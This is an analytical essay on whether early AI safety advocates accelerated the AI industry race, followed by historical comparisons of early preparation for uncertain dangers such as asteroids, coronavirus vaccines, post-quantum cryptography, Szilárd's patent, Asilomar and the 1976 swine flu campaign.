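DeepMind is the earliest case. Demis Hassabis and two others founded it in 2010 to build AGI, an aim that few serious scientists admitted to. According to an article on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, he hesitated before saying the term aloud that August at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference the Singularity Institute had helped to start. He and his co-founder Shane Legg used the trip to meet Thiel, who was funding the institute and then invested in DeepMind. Luke Nosek of Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, argued for the investment when most people considered AI a dead end, according to Shortform's (2026) summary of an interview with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby.

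According to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Thiel stopped investing in the company by late 2012 because he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream. If it was that mainstream, other investors would have funded such a company by then, and Thiel's early support may have brought DeepMind forward by only about two years. The reviewer finds it bizarre that anyone thought DeepMind too mainstream in 2012, so his support could have brought it forward by more than that.

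Safety concerns contributed more directly to the founding of OpenAI. Hassabis hoped to bring the best AI developers into a single team, which could then work carefully without rivals. Musk tried to buy DeepMind in 2014, but it chose Google. Musk feared that one corporation would control AI, and he reacted strongly when Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. A later meeting of DeepMind's safety board, intended to make the company's AI project safer, also helped lead to OpenAI. By Mallaby's account, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, listened to DeepMind's plans, and then supported a competitor. OpenAI started in December 2015 with backing from Musk and Sam Altman.

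In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, eight times what it gave MIRI that year. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation. The foundation wanted to influence how OpenAI handled safety, but money for an AI company can also pay for making its systems more capable.

Anthropic came out of the same circle. 虎嗅网's *起底Anthropic前史* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, traces the connection to about 2008, when Dario Amodei began reading the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded. Amodei later advised Open Philanthropy, shared a house with Karnofsky around 2016, and then joined OpenAI. Karnofsky married Amodei's sister Daniela. The siblings left OpenAI with several colleagues in late 2020 or early 2021 to found Anthropic. Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million, and FTX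 and its sister company led the next round in 2022. The article is hostile to everyone involved, and the friendships alone show very little. The investments are much better evidence, because two of the largest donors to AI safety also funded a company that builds frontier models.

### Did they speed up the race?

In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knew about that decision first-hand, but he may have been partly teasing Yudkowsky, a critic who thought OpenAI's work could kill everyone.

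The release of ChatGPT is a more specific example of how adding a careful AI company can make the others less careful. AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until late 2022. According to Mallaby, OpenAI then hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Anthropic had built a chatbot and was holding it back, but this didn't slow the race, because OpenAI expected Anthropic to release it at any moment.

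The same growth curve for the safety field gives a rough estimate of how much research a faster race could prevent. If dangerous AI arrives two years sooner, the field loses its last two years of preparation, when it has the most people. On the curve from 2015 to 2025, the last two years contain about 1,600 researcher-years, slightly more than the 1,500 that early recruiting added by bringing growth forward two years. If early advocates brought safety research and dangerous AI forward by the same amount, they would have achieved roughly nothing on balance. The lost years may even be more valuable than the added ones, because researchers could have spent them studying systems much closer to the dangerous kind.

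One reply is that other companies would have built the same systems at about the same time. Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, so at least two very rich companies wanted advanced AI research by 2014. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first chief scientist, had already helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition program that convinced many researchers that neural networks worked. But Altman said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that "it's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him about it.

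These accounts are compatible. Neural networks had become fashionable by 2014, but the goal of making them as capable as people had not. Hassabis rejected Facebook's offer because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to consider AI more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Around 2019, DeepMind itself underestimated how much AI would improve if developers trained larger models. Without OpenAI, large companies would probably have built excellent software for recognising images and recommending advertisements before discovering what very large language models could do. Google had most of the necessary techniques and computers, so a delay of one to four years seems more plausible than one of decades. But Altman benefits from the story that he saw what nobody else did, so the shorter end of that range may be more likely.

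Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer disagrees, because much of the book describes Altman and Musk starting one for reasons that had nothing to do with competition from China. The reviewer also points out that countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons even when they were more hostile to each other than America and China are now. Those agreements show that governments can restrain a race once they see the danger, but they are weaker evidence that governments would have done so in 2015, when almost none were paying attention.

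Another reply is that someone was going to lead the race, and it was better for the leaders to be people who worried about safety. One LessWrong commenter had expected AGI to come from finance or from companies with no interest in the danger, and considers what happened clearly better. Some evidence supports this view, since the heads of the leading companies talk openly about catastrophe and their safety teams publish research that reflects badly on their own products. A company run by people who had never heard the arguments about AI risk might not have done either of these things.

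However, leaders' concerns about AI often had little effect when they conflicted with business. Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, pressed Google hard to accept an ethics and safety board, but the reviewer thinks he lacked the political skill to succeed. OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023 and failed. Musk, who feared that a big corporation would control AI, has since merged his AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that a movement this close to the companies can no longer lead the opposition to them. MIRI, which now wants all AI development to stop until someone solves alignment, says its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

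There is therefore a fairly strong case that early advocates sped up the race between 2010 and 2023, though by a few years at most. Whether their influence inside the companies was worth it depends on decisions those companies haven't made yet. If a company's leader delays a dangerous model even once, at a moment when it matters, that could make up for several lost years. Talking about danger while releasing models as fast as competitors do would not make up for any.

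### Would people have worried anyway?

The early advocates also deserve less credit if people would have started to worry as soon as they used a chatbot. The basic warning didn't depend on the Singularity Institute, since the mathematician Norbert Wiener had published it in 1960. In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the danger at some length in a 2004 book, apparently without having learned of it from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. None of the three started a research field, so a good argument wasn't enough to create one. But computers were much weaker then, and the same arguments might have attracted researchers in 2016 without an institute's help.

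Citations could help show which writers later researchers learned from, but researchers may also cite someone for other reasons. In 2016, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell credited Wiener with stating the problem clearly. They might have got the idea from him, or they might have learned it from newer writers and cited Wiener because computer scientists respected him. An interviewer could ask researchers when they first took the danger seriously and what they had just read, although memories of this are unreliable after ten years.

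Some people who seem to have changed their minds because of chatbots had heard the arguments long before. Hinton began warning the public in 2023, but Mallaby recounts an earlier conversation in which Bostrom asked Hinton why he was doing research he expected governments to misuse. Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He may have been convinced later by the new models alone, or by seeing them when he already knew what to look for.

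In AI Impacts' surveys, the share of AI researchers who wanted safety research to have more priority rose from just under half in 2016 to 69% in 2022, then barely changed in 2023. The 2022 survey took place in the summer, several months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have caused most of the rise. Early advocates may have caused part of it, but so may rapid progress in AI, such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

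The public and governments paid little attention to AI risk until ChatGPT was released, and then moved quickly. Less than four months later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. By November, Britain had held an international summit on AI safety, 28 countries had signed its declaration, and both Britain and America were setting up safety institutes. This timing suggests that chatbots created most of the demand for action, while early advocates had people, arguments and organisations ready. Without those advocates, governments would probably still have acted, but perhaps a year or two later and with fewer experts to hire.

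Comparing countries could test whether early safety work increased concern about AI. Some countries had many early safety researchers and others had almost none, but chatbots reached both at about the same time. If politicians and scientists in the second group became worried just as quickly and asked for similar measures, the early work made little difference to concern. The comparison would be imperfect because ideas and open letters also cross borders.

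Early advocates also tied the subject to a particular movement. Yudkowsky and many early researchers belonged to the rationalist community. In *EA Safety* (2026), Rao describes watching that community grow over nearly 20 years from a blog into a powerful network of institutions that shape the future of AI. Politicians can attack such a network instead of answering its arguments. In 2026, the Trump administration blamed effective altruism for spreading AI "doom" (Forlini, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). Critics of the administration called this a distraction from growing public concern about AI. If they are right, worry about AI has now spread far beyond the people who started it, and its association with their movement may do more harm than good.

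### Ord's advice after twelve years

In a 2014 essay, Ord advised putting growth and course-setting ahead of research on specific risks. On 16 January 2026, Toby Tremlett, who works on the Effective Altruism Forum, shared the essay again with a poll on whether the movement should have "invested more in community growth at the expense of research" over the last decade.

Three people explained their answers. Mjreard agreed only slightly, recorded as "20% agree" in *All of Toby Tremlett's Comments + Replies*, a Forum page that collects the discussion. Mjreard thought the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems require, and that people and money had repeatedly left projects that were good at producing growth. But Mjreard also thought the decade had been a marked success, which made it hard to be confident that a different plan would have been better. Ulf Graf thought it might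 have been worth investing in growth the way the School for Moral Ambition does, by encouraging students at places such as Harvard to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre said her answer mostly reflected her view that people who expect dangerous AI soon have too much influence on the discussion.

These answers are weak evidence about whether Ord was right. All three people use the movement's own forum, and the poll was about the whole effective altruism community, which also works on global poverty and animal welfare. A person could want that community to be larger and still think AI safety had the right balance.

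The poll also treats growth and research as alternatives, although research was one of the main ways the field grew. In a 2014 comment on Ord's essay, a reader argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought in researchers. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's early account of the alignment problem more valuable than MIRI's theorems. Spending less on such research would probably have slowed the field's growth.

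The field now has too few supervisors, which supports Ord's view. If juniors need about five years to become senior, anyone who joined by 2020 could be supervising others now. Much of the early technical research on specific designs turned out to be about the wrong kind of AI, as Ord had feared.

However, Ord assumed that people who joined would work to reduce the risk, and some of them helped to build the companies instead. Suppose 90 of every 100 recruits went into safety research and the other 10 made AI more capable. Recruiting them reduced the risk only if those 10 did, on average, less than nine times as much harm as the average safety researcher did good. An ordinary engineer at an AI company probably does less harm than that, because someone else would have taken the job. A founder or an early investor might do more, and a single one could do enough harm to outweigh the work of all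 the other recruits.

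## Early preparation for unlikely dangers in other fields

People in other fields have also prepared for dangers that seemed unlikely or distant, and we now know how some of those dangers turned out. These cases can show how much money and effort early preparation takes and whether it is still useful when the forecast behind it is wrong, though they can't show how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### Asteroids and coronaviruses

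In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated that a large asteroid or comet had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the Earth within a century and killing much of humanity. Morrison often said that fewer people were looking for such objects than worked at a single McDonald's restaurant. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. It spent about $4 million a year, and astronomers reached the goal around 2010. None of the large asteroids they found is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years.

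The search lowered the estimated risk. If astronomers have found 95% of the large objects and none of those will hit, about 5% of the original 1-in-10,000 risk remains, or 1 in 200,000. The search was also worth funding before anyone knew the result. A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a quarter of six billion people is an expected loss of 150,000 lives. If people could have deflected any asteroid they found in time, about $50 million of searching saved an expected 140,000 of those lives, at roughly $350 each. Chevalier's figure of $0.75 million per life is much higher partly because she counted a larger budget, and only American lives over ten years. Deflection would have cost far more than the search, but it would have been necessary only if the search had found an asteroid on a collision course.

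Research on coronavirus proteins was also cheap. SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012 had shown that new coronaviruses could kill people, so virologists considered another outbreak quite likely, though few put a number on the chance of a pandemic. A coronavirus enters a cell using its spike protein, which changes shape in the process. A vaccine should show the immune system the earlier shape, but the protein tends to flip into the later one. In 2017 a team of about twenty, including Jason McLellan, Barney Graham and Andrew Ward, reported that two small changes to the MERS spike held it in its earlier shape.

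Within days of Chinese scientists publishing the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, vaccine designers made two changes to its spike protein that came from earlier research. Moderna's vaccine, first given to a volunteer on 16 March, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine both used these changes. AstraZeneca's vaccine worked without them, though less well in trials, so the earlier research probably improved the vaccines rather than making them possible. By one widely cited estimate, Covid vaccines prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year, so even 1% of the credit would amount to about 140,000 lives saved.

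MERS never became a pandemic, but the research on it was useful because SARS-CoV-2 was a close relative with a similar spike protein. MIRI's mathematics was not useful in this way because the AI that companies later built did not closely resemble the agents it described.

### Encryption against a computer that didn't exist

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. RSA, a common method, is secure only if nobody can split a very large number into its prime factors. In 1994 Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do some calculations much faster, could find those factors, although nobody had built one anywhere near powerful enough.

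Mosca (2015) estimated a one-in-seven chance that quantum computers would break RSA-2048, a standard form of encryption, by 2026. He also explained that people should start replacing such encryption early, because spies can store messages now and read them later. If information must stay secret for *x* years and replacing the encryption takes *y* years, people must begin at least *x* + *y* years before the first computer that can break it. If *x* and *y* are both ten, they must start twenty years ahead.

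The American standards agency NIST began looking in 2015 for replacements for cryptography that quantum computers could break. NIST (2024) reports that its eight-year effort assessed 82 algorithms from 25 countries and produced three standards. If five people worked on each algorithm, about 400 people took part, many of them part-time. The danger still hasn't arrived. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that the estimated number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen from tens of millions to about 10,000. But according to NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, suitable machines "may be years or decades away".

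A different danger arrived first. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public. The new NIST standards aren't affected because they rely on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

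Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had told the operators of sensitive American networks to speed up the switch immediately (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). Eight technology companies backed the government's advice in the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). If NIST had started looking for replacements only when AI found the weaknesses, a process as long as the original one would have ended in 2034. NIST would probably have moved faster in an emergency, but experts would then have had less time to try to break the new algorithms before they came into wide use.

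Some of this was luck, because AI could instead have found a weakness in the mathematics NIST chose to resist quantum computers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no system in use depended on it. NIST had allowed for such surprises by making one of its three standards a backup that uses a different kind of mathematics, and it was still evaluating others. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) concludes that being able to change algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them.

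### A lone physicist and a scientific conference

Sceptics of AI safety work have pointed to six features that seem to make it unlikely to succeed. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) looks for past efforts with the same features. It considers the physicist Leo Szilárd's secret patent on the nuclear chain reaction a reasonably good example. Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) applies the same test to a 1975 meeting on genetic engineering, which fits less well.

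| Feature | Szilárd's patent, 1934 | Asilomar conference, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is unlike earlier ones | Yes | Partly, though less so than AI |
| Leading scientists aren't very concerned | Yes, for at least five years | No, several of them organised the response |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes | Yes |
| The response helps only against this danger | Mostly, though it might have encouraged useful research | Mostly, though it also made laboratories safer |
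| People get little feedback on whether they are succeeding | Probably | Yes |
| Action starts at least 15 years before the expected danger | Plausibly | No |

Szilárd filed his patent eleven years before the first atomic bomb. Weart, a historian of physics, writes that for more than five years Szilárd alone concentrated on nuclear energy and the secrecy it might require. Szilárd had no evidence that a suitable nuclear reaction existed, because nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. The historian Alex Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. Szilárd hoped the patent would persuade the British authorities to fund his research, but they didn't fund it. He also wanted to begin with the wrong elements. Wellerstein thinks the patent helped mainly by keeping Szilárd interested, so that he understood what fission meant as soon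 as he heard of it.

In 1939 Szilárd asked other physicists to stop publishing results that might help Germany build a bomb. By Szilárd's later account, Enrico Fermi at first thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, meaning about 10%. Physicists in America, Britain and Denmark agreed to keep quiet, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France published his results, and several countries then began nuclear weapons programmes. A single refusal can defeat this kind of secrecy. If five laboratories each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree would be only 33%.

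MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Grace, concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Wellerstein gives the campaign more credit because it got physicists used to checking papers for security before publication, a system that later became part of the secrecy around the Manhattan Project.

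The scientists at Asilomar could already do the experiments they were considering. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory had joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from a common gut bacterium. A colleague objected to putting the result into live bacteria, and Berg stopped. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause some kinds of experiment, and they all did. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February, ended the pause and recommended safety rules. Berg later recalled that the committee thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but that nobody could say the risk was zero.

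Grace writes that the danger turned out to be "close to non-existent". James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, recalled that his group had to wait about two years to do the experiments it wanted. In return, laboratories became safer in general, and scientists gained the public's trust. Nobody can be sure that the rules would have worked against a real danger. One precaution was to use bacteria that supposedly couldn't survive outside the laboratory, but later experiments showed that they sometimes could. Grace also points out that if dangerous organisms escape once a month, and the first escape would destroy civilisation, procedures that halve the rate would delay the disaster by only about a month.

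Asilomar is evidence that people don't always need to build a field decades ahead. Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the new DNA methods many years in advance, yet scientists had safety rules within about two years of the discovery that made the experiments easy. The field was small, and funding bodies could enforce the rules. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that such an agreement would be harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure are stronger. Both are intense in AI.

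Early AI safety work resembled Szilárd's efforts more than Asilomar, because a few people were worrying about machines that nobody could build yet. The comparison with Asilomar fits better in 2026 than when Grace wrote, because many leading AI scientists are now worried and can experiment on capable systems.

### The vaccination campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Experts' private estimates of the chance of a new pandemic ranged from 2% to 20% or more. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided about $135 million. Vaccinations began in October, although the virus hadn't spread beyond the base.

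About 45 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the campaign in December. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all. At least 25 people died. The head of the Centers for Disease Control, which had promoted the campaign, lost his job.

The decision to vaccinate could have been right even though it turned out badly. Suppose a pandemic would have killed one in a thousand of the 45 million people vaccinated, and the vaccine would have protected all of them. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, vaccinating them saved an expected 900 lives, far more than the 25 deaths it caused. Officials could also have stored the vaccine and waited for the virus to spread. If waiting would have saved only 30,000 people in a pandemic instead of 45,000, vaccinating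 at once was better if the chance of a pandemic was above about 1 in 600.

By October the virus had not spread for eight months, so the chance may well have fallen below that. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. Officials could have ordered the vaccine in March and set a date to reconsider whether to use it. The calculation also leaves out lost public trust, which could have caused more deaths than the side effects if it made people refuse other vaccines.

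### Cheap research and costly action

Searching for asteroids, studying spike proteins and developing new encryption would have done little harm if the dangers had never come. A vaccination campaign exposes millions of healthy people to a possible side effect, so its organisers need more confidence that the danger is real.

Post-quantum cryptography shows that inexpensive research can be done before committing to expensive action. A few hundred specialists chose the new standards while the danger was uncertain, which gave everyone else the option of switching later. Replacing the encryption in the world's computers is expensive, and many organisations waited for stronger evidence before doing it. Waiting was risky because messages already copied will stay vulnerable even after the encryption is replaced.

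The Manhattan Project was a much more expensive response to uncertainty. Vannevar Bush, the official who pushed it into production, expected it to cost $400 million, but it cost $2 billion. According to *Are you really in a race?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the project's funding peaked at 0.4% of GDP, and the fear of a German bomb that motivated it was mistaken, because Germany decided against a similar programme in 1942. That fear was reasonable in 1939, but better intelligence after 1942 could have been very valuable.

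Even a warning that takes little effort can set off action with serious consequences. In 1939, Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him about German atomic bombs. Wellerstein doubts that their letter started the Manhattan Project, though popular histories often treat it that way. He thinks the decisive push came from British scientists in 1941, and that the American programme would have followed much the same timetable without the letter. If the popular histories were right, a few pages of early warning would have helped bring nuclear weapons into the world.

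### The cases nobody remembers

These cases are a poor guide to how often early preparation helps, because people mostly know about them for their outcomes. Historians write about Szilárd because nuclear weapons turned out to be real. If fission didn't exist, he would be an obscure physicist with a confused patent. Wellerstein says the patent looks visionary only if you ignore everything in it that was wrong. Grace makes a similar point about Asilomar. The main actions there achieved their immediate goals, but she says this may be because she chose them in hindsight for their importance.

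An example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 groups each prepare for a different danger that has a 5% chance of occurring. Five of the dangers occur, and preparation helps against three of them. If people remember all three successes but only a tenth of the other 97 efforts, a later reader will find about 13 cases, and nearly a quarter of them will be successes, compared with 3% of all the efforts.

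Memory can also make precautions seem less useful than they were. The swine flu campaign is famous because it went wrong, and a successful precaution may look like a waste. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Very little failed on 1 January, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax, but successful repairs would also have left computers working.

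The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) found only six cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI development, two of which were the physicists' secrecy campaign and Asilomar. AI Impacts asks whether successful examples are scarce because few people make such efforts or because the efforts tend to fail. Only the second explanation would be a reason for pessimism, and we can't tell which is right from a list of successes. Ord (2022) similarly warns that the atomic bomb is a single case that might have turned out differently.

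A fair sample would have to start with a list that people made before they knew the outcomes. For example, a historian could take every danger that a scientific journal or a government committee raised in 1970, including those that sound silly now and those nobody prepared for, and record for each the probability people gave it then, the number of people who worked on it and what they spent. Somebody who didn't know the outcome would then judge whether the preparation was sensible given the evidence at the time. Estimating what would have happened without the preparation would still take judgement.

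The sample would also have to be large. If experts gave each of 100 dangers a 5% chance and were right on average, about five would occur, though chance alone could easily make it two or eight. A sample of 100 would therefore be enough to discover that the true rate was 20%, but not to tell 4% from 6%. Only the five or so dangers that occurred would directly test whether the preparations worked, so a historian who wanted fifty such tests would need about a thousand dangers.
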